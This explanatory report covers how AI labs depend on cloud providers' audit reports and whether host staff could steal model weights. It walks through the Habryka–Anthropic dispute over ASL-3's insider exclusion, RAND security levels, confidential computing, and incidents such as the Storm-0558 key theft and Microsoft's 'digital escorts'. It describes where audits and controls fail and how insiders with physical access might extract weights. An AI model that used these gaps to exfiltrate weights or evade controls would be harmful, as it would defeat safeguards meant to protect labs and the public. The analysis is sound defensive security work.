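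The PCAOB's advice to auditors would also suit a lab reviewing its cloud provider. The PCAOB suggests asking what the SOC report excludes, whether the company has the required customer controls and whether anyone has tested them. It also suggests asking how long ago the report's period ended and what may have changed at the provider since then. If a lot has changed, the auditor may want a newer report or further tests.

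### Do customers read what they rely on?

The lab's reports and the provider's reports often don't connect, even when the rules require it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) covered five US military systems running on three commercial cloud services. All three services had the right FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations. Each system's authorizing official had to review the provider's security documents before approving the system and periodically afterward. The documents included an assessor's annual report, a list of known weaknesses and monthly monitoring reports.

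None of the five officials had reviewed all the required documents, and their explanations varied:

- The Army's official didn't know about the requirement to consider the provider's risks.
- The Navy's official relied on scans of the Navy's own system and on the earlier authorizations.
- One Air Force official reported reviewing the risks before the first approval, but had no evidence of it and hadn't reviewed the later monitoring documents.
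- The other Air Force official relied on internal scans after approving the system.
- The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents.

All five believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department processes had reduced the risk enough. But the inspectors found unfixed weaknesses at the providers, including some that could let attackers bypass login checks or gain more privileges. Scans of the military's own systems wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

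Five systems is a small sample, though the Inspector General thought the problem might be systemic. The Army and Navy agreed to reevaluate their systems. The government's oversight website lists the recommendation to the Air Force as still open.

In *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found somewhat better results at four civilian agencies. GAO examined two cloud systems at each agency and rated continuous monitoring, which combines several tasks, as complete for only three of the eight. But agencies showed that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six of the eight systems. The State Department and the Small Business Administration each failed to show such reviews for one system.

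The Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed its providers' reports for both of its systems, but it lost marks because it couldn't show that it had collected and reviewed audit logs, the records of activity on a system. An agency can therefore review its provider's reports and still neglect its own share of the work.

GAO's result doesn't prove that agencies have improved since 2023. GAO chose its agencies partly at random but warns that the sample can't represent the whole government. The Inspector General's test was also broader, because it covered the documents supporting the original authorizations as well as the later monitoring reports.

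There doesn't seem to be a comparable public study of AI labs. A lab with valuable weights has a strong reason to read its hosts' reports carefully, and it probably has more security engineers to do so than the Small Business Administration. But it could also assume, as the military officials did, that a qualified assessor has already dealt with the provider's risks.

### Matching the two reports line by line

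The most direct remedy is to put the lab's report and the provider's report side by side and match their controls. A lab could do it like this:

1. List every control that the lab needs the provider to operate, including any that its own SOC 2 report leaves out.
2. Find the provider's matching control and record the auditor's test result.
3. Check that the result covers the right service, location and dates.
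4. List every duty that the provider assigns to customers, and find the lab's matching control and evidence that it works.
5. Assign someone to each item that has no match.

Public documents are enough to try this on a few items. The customers in the second and third rows are hypothetical.

| Item to match | What the other side provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR assumes that AWS destroys hardware that hosted its systems | AWS decommissions storage media under federal guidelines before giving up control of them (2024) | Close, but METR should ask whether "decommission" always means "destroy" |
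| A customer uses the Calgary region from October 2023 | AWS's audit includes Calgary from February 15, 2024 | No match for four and a half months |
| AWS shows customers their key records only if they turn on CloudTrail | The lab requires logging, but only on accounts that serve customers | No match for accounts that hold weights |

This work takes time. AWS's SOC 2 report runs to 185 pages, according to Secureframe's *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report*, and AWS issues a new one twice a year. A lab with six hosts would have to repeat the work for each, and every host describes its controls in its own words. That may be more effort than the risk justifies for a small company with one website, but a few full-time staff would be a minor expense for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

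Matching the lab's reports against the provider's is most useful for finding unassigned duties, because the lab can usually fix those itself. It also reveals gaps in dates, buildings and landlords, but the lab needs something more from the provider to close them.

The lab could close much of the time gap by ending its audit period on March 31 or September 30, the dates AWS and Azure both use. Its auditor would have to wait six to ten weeks for the hosts' reports, but the lab could then review evidence for the same twelve months before its own report came out. But other hosts may use other dates, and the lab may have chosen June 30 to suit its customers. For buildings, the lab could ask for a confidential list of site codes like Digital Realty's, and its contract could require the host to obtain and share each landlord's report.

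### Reports that software can read

In June 2026, AWS began publishing its SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports in a machine-readable format as well as in PDF. It was the first major cloud provider to do so, according to *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available* (Fischer, 2026). The format, NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), stores security information as structured data. AWS expects it to reduce manual work and is asking customers how they use it.

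A lab could write a program that compares the services covered by AWS's report with those on its AWS bill every day, and alerts an engineer when the lab starts using one that isn't covered. The program could also compare each new report with the last one to find new exceptions or changes in customers' duties. Software can easily do both checks, which are tedious for people.

The benefit is smaller if only one side uses the format. If the lab's own SOC 2 report and its other hosts' reports were available only as PDFs, much of the matching would still involve PDFs. An AI model could read them and suggest matches, but someone would need to check its suggestions, because two controls can have similar descriptions and differ in an important detail, like METR's "destruction" and AWS's "decommissioning".

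The new format also doesn't change what AWS's auditor examined. The period covered by the machine-readable Spring 2026 report still ends on March 31, and a program can't use the report to find a campus that AWS hasn't identified.

It would also have done little for the military officials in the 2023 audit. The Army's official didn't know that the job included considering the provider's risks, and the Marine Corps official hadn't requested the documents. A lab could avoid that problem with software that downloads each new report and assigns a particular engineer a task, which the engineer can't close without recording a decision on every exception and unmatched duty.

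## Does anyone certify that a cloud provider's staff cannot take model weights?

No public audit report or certificate seems to state that a cloud provider's staff cannot take model weights. Auditors check some of the relevant controls, such as how a cloud provider approves its employees' access to machines. AWS has also commissioned an outside review of a server design meant to keep its staff out. Anthropic has written rules for the companies that host its models. In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking a promise about its weights, and two Anthropic employees replied publicly.

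The problem is hard because a chip has to read a model's weights to run the model. A lab can encrypt the weights on disk, so that a technician who steals the disk gets nothing useful. But on an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted in memory while the chip uses them to answer a prompt. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them.

### The ASL-3 security standard

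Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, included a tier called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For models in that tier, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers it meant.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? |
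|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it | No |
| Insiders whom a state has compromised | No |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | No |
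| About ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No |

Earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained the wider exclusion in its change log. One concern behind ASL-3 was that a model could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reasoned that this danger depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It therefore thought the few employees who might be able to steal a model wouldn't change the risk much.

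Anthropic put the standard into practice as a precaution the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to weights must get a second person's approval each time, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so a thief would need a long time to send out such large files. Neither measure would do much to stop a host's technician with physical access to the server, because the technician doesn't need Anthropic's approval and might not need the network.

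Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats, and it required partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, audit logs and approval of access. But its summary of physical attacks describes office break-ins and coercion of employees, and does not mention data centers.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic there. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) goes roughly like this:

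1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, which includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Copies of the weights must therefore sit in a large number of ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the team could alter entry logs or redirect network traffic and get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude.
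4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably in violation of its policy.

Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had written down. He didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

The evidence about where the weights are is not quite conclusive, because a host can sell access to a model that runs somewhere else, as AWS does with the version of Claude that Anthropic operates itself. But all three companies are on Anthropic's list of cloud suppliers, so copies of the weights are very likely stored with all three by now, though perhaps not in every region.

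Habryka may have dismissed the exemption for about ten very capable groups too quickly. He argued that Amazon wouldn't need an unknown software flaw to steal from its own data center, and that a list with room for companies like Amazon would run well past ten. But Anthropic defined the exemption by what a group is capable of, regardless of the method it uses in a particular theft. All three hyperscalers have enormous resources and employ people to find unknown flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exemption also applies to them, since a stolen copy of Claude would add little to Google's ability to cause a catastrophe. This would have been a decent defense, but Anthropic relied on other arguments.

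### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He declined to discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

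Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, thought the threat was out of scope. In his view, people at a host who have access to the relevant systems are also sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic had never promised to stop them. He described this as separate from Clinton's point about security at the hosts.

Both replies could be true. Karnofsky's answer is about whether Anthropic kept its word, so it wouldn't reassure someone worried about the security of the weights. Clinton's first answer would, if there were evidence for it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's one-sentence list of the controls that partners must have, which Anthropic published without test results for any host.

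### Who is an insider?

The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka. Anthropic attached its footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", and justified the exclusion in the change log on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment. That clause would serve little purpose if the standard excluded the partner's whole staff.

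Karnofsky pointed to the definition of "insider" used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It depends on authorized access and can include people who work for other companies, which is a normal way for security professionals to use the word. Habryka answered that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. This is weak evidence because some of them were probably his acquaintances, but it suggests that ordinary readers of the policy would have expected more protection than Karnofsky thought it offered.

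The two readings also differ in how many people Anthropic has to trust. Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky had a count, but Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, so he thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders.

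They turned out to be talking about different kinds of access. In the footnote, a sophisticated insider is someone with access to "systems that process model weights". A data center manager may be able to open the cabinet and log in to the machine without being authorized to see the weights. Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently.

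This was an important concession. If the exclusion covers everyone who can get at the machines, then it covers the executives in Habryka's scenario and many people Anthropic has never met. If it covers only people with authorized access to the weights, then Anthropic did owe protection against most of the hosts' executives and technicians. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he wasn't personally confident of that. So on the narrower reading, whether Anthropic was keeping its promise depends on how well its hosts' machines resist someone with physical access.

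Under the policy, Anthropic resolves unintentional ambiguity by following the judgment of its CEO or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Habryka suggested three ways to clarify it. He preferred an explicit exemption for major compute providers. Failing that, Anthropic could replace the word "insider", or at least define it.

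### Would a host rob its own customer?

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has a team whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current level. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which shows that a large company's employees will sometimes commit serious fraud under pressure.

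Habryka also sketched how theft might be profitable. If 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best AI model, and stealing Claude's weights raises its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, the theft is worth about 3% of the company. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it pays off on average unless getting caught would destroy more than about 30% of the company's value.

These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out several deterrents. Executives who ordered a theft could go to prison, whatever happened to the share price. Other customers would have reason to leave a cloud provider that had stolen from one of them. All three companies are also investors in Anthropic, so they would be harming their own investments. Karnofsky is probably right that a theft approved by senior executives is unlikely.

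But Anthropic didn't limit its promise to attackers with a good motive, so this doesn't settle whether it kept the promise. A host's staff could also become a threat without an executive's order, if a criminal group bribed a technician or a foreign government recruited one. A bribed technician would have less help than Habryka's team and would face the host's guards and logs, which are much better suited to catching one dishonest employee than to resisting the people who run them. Anthropic's policy explicitly excludes the case where a government recruits the technician.

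### Later versions of the policy

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or a revision in the next version. Anthropic (2026) released that version, 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It was a complete rewrite, and three smaller updates followed, the last on May 26. Anthropic's public summaries of these four versions don't mention insiders or compute providers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, groups the policy changes since the previous report under five headings, including new thresholds for dangerous capabilities and new rules on redaction. None of the headings is about insiders or hosts. If Anthropic did settle the meaning of "insider", it hasn't announced this among the changes.

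The rewrite also moved detailed security goals into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic treats the roadmap's items as public goals rather than commitments. In the roadmap, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as rigorous as those of ASL-3 and hopes they will still stop most attackers, but says it can't guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

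On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms on its machines to its security goals. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which come without a cloud provider's virtualization software. It aims to make a strong majority of the improvements on its wider security list by July 2027. The public version of its roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the roadmap concerns other companies' staff.

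### What auditors check about a provider's staff

A hyperscaler's SOC 2 report contains relevant evidence. Under the AICPA's criteria for logical access, an auditor looks at how the provider approves its employees' access to systems, whether they have more access than their jobs require, and how quickly it removes access when someone leaves. Under the criterion for physical access, the auditor looks at who can enter the data centers. An employee should find it harder to take model weights using an old password or a colleague's badge at a company that passes a Type 2 examination.

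These tests check who gets access, and they show much less about what someone with approved access could take. An auditor can confirm that all 40 technicians on an access list belong there without asking whether any of them could read a customer's data in memory. For extra protection, Google sells Access Approval and Microsoft sells Customer Lockbox, which let customers approve or refuse certain requests by the provider's staff to reach their data. These tools work for requests that go through the official channel.

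Audits are particularly ill-suited to Habryka's scenario, because management backs the thieves. A SOC 2 auditor gets many of the records from management, and the auditor's report includes a standard warning that people can circumvent controls. An executive who could have entry logs altered to hide a theft could have this done before the auditor asked for them, though each extra person involved would make word of the theft more likely to leak.

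Anthropic's own policy doesn't provide this certification either. Anthropic counted its SOC 2 report and ISO certifications among the audits that supported ASL-3, but its SOC 2 auditor normally wouldn't test the cloud providers' staff. Anthropic also planned to have an outside party review its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review would focus on whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote a report on its cloud providers without finding out whether their technicians could take the weights.

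### AWS's Nitro design

AWS makes a much stronger claim about its staff than a SOC 2 auditor would. On its Nitro servers, AWS moved networking, storage and management onto separate cards and minimized the virtualization software on the main processor. The servers have no administrator login, and AWS staff maintain them through a limited set of commands, which the system checks and records. According to AWS, none of those commands can access a customer's memory, and even its most privileged employees cannot bypass this restriction.

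The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". This is probably the closest thing to a certification that a cloud provider's staff cannot take model weights. It is evidence against the idea that an AWS executive could walk up to a server and log in, so it would weaken Habryka's argument if the argument depended on that being possible.

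However, NCC Group reviewed the architecture, and even a sound architecture can have mistakes in its code or change after the review. The claims it examined were mainly about how staff can operate the machines. They don't guarantee that nobody with tools and plenty of time could take a server apart and read its memory. AWS also writes and signs the software on the Nitro cards, so enough of the right engineers could in principle conspire to change it, although AWS's code review rules are meant to make that difficult. The review doesn't cover the machines at Google, Microsoft or the smaller hosts.

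### RAND's security levels

A better certificate would need a standard to certify against. The research organization RAND proposed one in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab should probably be able to stop | Their approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
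| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A dishonest technician at a cloud provider fits best under RAND's SL3. A commenter on Habryka's post noted that RAND describes reducing the risk from insiders, "e.g., company employees", as a key goal of that level. The "e.g." suggests that other people can be insiders too, but the same commenter found that RAND discusses employees almost everywhere else. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point despite the similar name. Anthropic had committed to follow RAND's guidance only "where appropriate".

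An espionage team with an executive's help is harder to place on RAND's levels, which measure an attacker's resources. For a cloud provider's staff, position matters more. Such a team might have a small budget and still get further than a well-funded foreign agency, because it already has inside access.

The higher levels involve disconnecting systems that hold weights from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. It had mostly used the prototype to measure the loss of productivity, and gave less attention to equally strong physical security. It now plans to run some inference systems, the machines that answer prompts, in isolated environments soon. Isolation would make theft over the internet much harder, but a technician who works in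 the building is already inside.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the most direct technical answer to operator access. It uses special hardware to keep the host from reading a customer's data while a program is running. For a lab's weights, it could work like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before sending them to the host and keeps the key in a system that the host doesn't control.
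2. A server at the host starts in a protected mode. Its processor computes a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip, and sends it to the lab. This is called remote attestation.
4. The lab's key system checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the lab has approved.
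5. If both checks succeed, the lab sends the key in a form that only the protected software can open.
6. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The host's administrators, and the host's own virtualization software, can see only encrypted memory.

The lab's control of the key is essential. If the host's key system also holds the key, or can release it without the lab's checks, the host's staff may have another way to get the weights. METR's report left this question open.

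The lab also has to protect the software it approves. Remote attestation proves that a server is running a particular program, but if someone slipped a copying function into that program before the lab approved it, the server would pass the check and still leak the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to protect both the customer's prompts and the model's weights, and treats the process that builds the approved software as a likely target for attackers.

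Ordinary processors have had protected modes for years, but a large model runs mainly on specialized AI chips. If those chips don't support confidential computing, a protected program on the main processor has to decrypt the data and pass it to chips where the protection is weaker. Habryka cited this paper against Anthropic, arguing that most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centers and that Anthropic wouldn't have needed to make them if its hosts already followed them. The inference is plausible but not certain, since a company may publish a design that it has partly adopted.

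The hardware is already in commercial use. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its H100 and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell. Microsoft and Google rent out protected machines with H100s. In November 2025, Google announced a service that uses its own TPU chips to run Gemini models on users' private data in a protected environment. The service is mainly meant to protect users, but the same methods can protect weights.

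It's much less clear how far the labs use this hardware for their most valuable models. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap doesn't mention confidential computing, but parts of the roadmap are redacted, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic reports a prototype for "inference verification", which checks that a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. It also signs all the text that passes between its internal systems, which has caught one rare and harmless error. These measures could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model, but not that someone had copied it, because the original would still produce the right outputs.

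Confidential computing is also weakest against physical attacks, which are the strongest part of Habryka's argument. Researchers have shown such attacks on this kind of hardware, so a lab can't assume that it would withstand a team with unlimited time alone with the machine. It still removes easier methods, such as a host's administrator copying the memory with a few commands. Tampering with the hardware would take more skill and carry a greater risk of discovery. Habryka's claim that physical access defeats most defenses is therefore reasonably sound, but "without too much difficulty" is a guess about particular machines, and it becomes less likely to be true as hosts adopt this hardware.

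The lab must also trust the company that made the chip, because the attestation depends on that company's secret. When Claude runs on Nvidia chips in an Amazon building, Nvidia can vouch for the AI chips, and Amazon can't easily forge Nvidia's signature. But Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, where the company that vouches for the chip also employs the staff the lab wants to keep out.

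## What have real cloud failures shown about the division of responsibility?

Six well-documented failures since 2019 show that the division of responsibility can break down on the provider's side, on the customer's side or between the two. No auditor seems to have been the first to find any of them. A customer, reporters, independent researchers and a stranger who sent a tip found five, and the sixth was a drone attack, which was obvious when it happened.

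| Incident | Whose safeguard failed | Credential in force | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Microsoft's | FedRAMP authorization | The State Department, a customer |
| China-based engineers on Defense Department systems, 2025 | Microsoft's | FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations | Reporters |
| Flaw in Entra, Microsoft's login service, 2025 | Microsoft's | Probably SOC 2 | An independent researcher |
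| Capital One breach on AWS, 2019 | Capital One's | Unclear | A stranger who emailed the bank |
| Flaw in software that Azure installed on customers' machines, 2021 | Microsoft's, then partly the customers' | Unclear | A security company |
| Drone strikes on AWS data centers, 2026 | Arguably nobody's | Unclear | Obvious at once |

The credentials column is thin because public accounts of breaches rarely mention audit reports.

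The victims of these failures were mostly government agencies, a bank and ordinary businesses, and none of the failures began at an AI lab. But labs rent the same kinds of machines and depend on the same kinds of login systems, so they could suffer the same failures. The damage to a lab is harder to predict from these cases, because a lab that kept its own encryption keys might lose less than an agency whose email was stored in readable form on the provider's servers.

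### A key that Microsoft forgot to retire

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's login system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the holder in. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

A hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, did this to Microsoft in 2023. A panel of US officials and private security experts traced the causes in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024):

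1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021.
2. Staff replaced these keys by hand. After a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old.
3. Storm-0558 got hold of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including theft by an insider, and still didn't know how or when it had happened when the board finished its review.
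4. A consumer key should not have opened business accounts. But Microsoft hadn't properly updated the software that told the two kinds of key apart, so its business email service accepted both.
5. In May and June 2023 the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

All of the failed safeguards were Microsoft's. The forged tokens would have worked even if the State Department had reviewed its list of users every day. The board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records as many of its tokens as possible in a database so it can reject any it never issued.

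The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, and an alert written by its own staff helped confirm it. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day.

FedRAMP had authorized the government service that the hackers broke into, according to ProPublica. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal compliance requirements didn't consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have tested every required control and found nothing wrong with a seven-year-old key. A simple list of active keys sorted by age would have exposed it.

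A lab depends on its host in the same way. Its auditor can confirm that only six engineers have permission to read the stored weights, but a thief with a forged token would look like one of the six. METR's list of two assumed AWS controls doesn't include protection against forged tokens. OpenAI was running exclusively on Azure in 2023. According to the board, the cloud security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft first reported. Nothing public suggests that the group used the key against OpenAI.

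Microsoft canceled the key, fixed the flaw in its email service, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The board also recommended, among other changes, that all cloud providers log every access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers those logs free of charge for at least six months. This change would be especially useful to a lab, but it was only a recommendation, so the lab would have to check whether its host follows it.

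In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably been stolen from a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized that it had found no such file and told the board so in November, but it didn't correct its public explanation until March 2024. A customer who relied on an unaudited bridge letter could be misinformed for just as long.

### Who was typing the commands?

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for almost a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. To get around this rule, Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

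An engineer in China would file a request, and an escort would take it and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour that required a clearance but treated technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

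Microsoft responded that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training and that a separate internal process reviewed requests. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system said a malicious engineer could disrupt only a limited set of systems. Nobody has shown that an escorted engineer attacked the government.

Microsoft had a control, and escorts may well have attended every session as planned, but many of them couldn't understand what they were supervising. Under NIST's maintenance guidance, escorts should be "technically qualified". An auditor who checked only that an escort was present could have reported no exceptions.

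Microsoft had held a FedRAMP authorization for highly sensitive data since June 2016. It paid the firm Kratos for the annual assessments, and told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. About two-thirds of the way through its 125-page security plan of February 2025, Microsoft explained that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", without mentioning that some of these personnel were foreigners working abroad. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, thought officials had failed to ask the vendor "the perfect question".

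After ProPublica's first article, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work. It confirmed to the news outlet that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its cloud for civilian agencies. In September 2025 the department banned vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

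This is probably the closest public case to the problem of operator access at an AI lab's host. The Defense Department had a written rule about who could work on its systems, and it could read the provider's security plan, but its officials still missed the arrangement for about ten years. A lab with only a SOC 2 report would have had less chance of noticing. It could improve its chances by asking its host specific questions, such as which countries the maintenance staff work in, who employs them and whether the person supervising a session can read the code.

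### An authorization with a warning inside

The 2023 email theft also affected FedRAMP's already troubled review of GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for more sensitive government data. The Justice Department assessed GCC High and began using it in 2020, and FedRAMP started its own review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moves between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. According to ProPublica, they never got the detail they wanted, even for email, the first service they looked at.

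After the theft, a White House official called FedRAMP's interim director, who concluded from the call that the White House would support a firm stance. In October 2023 the director ended the review, after staff had spent 480 hours on it. A new director restarted it in 2024. The new reviewers finished only two of GCC High's many services. They found basic problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

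FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. It attached conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks. An agency that checked only the public listing would have seen an authorized product but not the warning, which was inside the package.

Microsoft disputes much of this. Its main contact for the review told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. Microsoft also says it provided extensive technical documentation and that repeated exchanges are normal when reviewing a very large cloud. The lack of a standard is a fair complaint, but FedRAMP reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

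A former reviewer told ProPublica that two outside assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos, had privately admitted they struggled to get enough information from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. If the reviewer is right, the assessors noticed the problem but left it out of the documents that customers use.

A lab that has committed billions of dollars to a cloud host could end up in the Justice Department's position, so the lab has the most influence over the host before signing the contract.

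### One flaw, every customer

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from one test organization gave him data from another. In *One Token to rule them all*, he traces this to two weaknesses in Entra, which manages logins for Azure and Microsoft 365. Microsoft's internal services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from. An attacker who combined the two could have taken over almost any customer's organization, except probably those in separate national clouds.

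Customers could do nothing to prevent this. The tokens bypassed the access rules that customers set in Entra, and an attacker could have read a customer's user records without leaving a log. An attacker posing as an administrator could also have taken control of the customer's Azure resources, which for a lab could include the storage that holds its weights. Changes to accounts usually left a log, but they would have appeared to come from a real administrator.

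Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw. Its entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Microsoft told customers in its notice that they didn't need to do anything, which SecurityWeek thought might give them a false sense of security. But publishing the notice was a modest improvement, because providers often fix flaws in their own systems without registering them publicly. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board had urged providers to disclose even the flaws that customers don't need to patch. Customers who never hear of a flaw can't look for signs that someone exploited it.

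If Azure's SOC 2 audits followed their usual overlapping periods in 2025, two of them covered July, and Entra was presumably in scope. Outsiders can't see whether the auditor recorded an exception. Blaming the auditor for missing the flaw beforehand would be harsh, because a SOC 2 auditor tests controls such as code review and doesn't attack every interface. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that Microsoft missed it too, during a company-wide security overhaul announced in 2023.

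### Capital One's side of the line

The 2019 Capital One breach is the best-known case in which the customer was at fault. An intruder got through a misconfigured firewall and stole the data of about 100 million Americans and six million Canadians from the bank's storage on AWS, according to MIT Technology Review's *A hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers*. The FBI arrested a former AWS employee, but that doesn't make this a case of operator access, because the bank was responsible for configuring the firewall.

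Capital One learned of the theft on July 17, 2019, when a stranger emailed its address for security tips. The email linked to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Prosecutors quoted the email, and Bloomberg Law's *Tipster's Email Led to Arrest in Massive Capital One Data Breach* (2019) reprints it. The bank fixed the configuration within two days.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for moving important operations to the cloud without an effective way to assess the risks, and for taking too long to correct the problems. The bank's internal auditors had also missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed the cloud, according to the Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020).

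Any certificates that AWS held in 2019 could have been accurate and still not have prevented the Capital One breach, because AWS's auditors don't check a customer's firewall. Capital One was a large, closely regulated bank with its own audit department, so a lab shouldn't assume that skilled staff will catch every configuration mistake.

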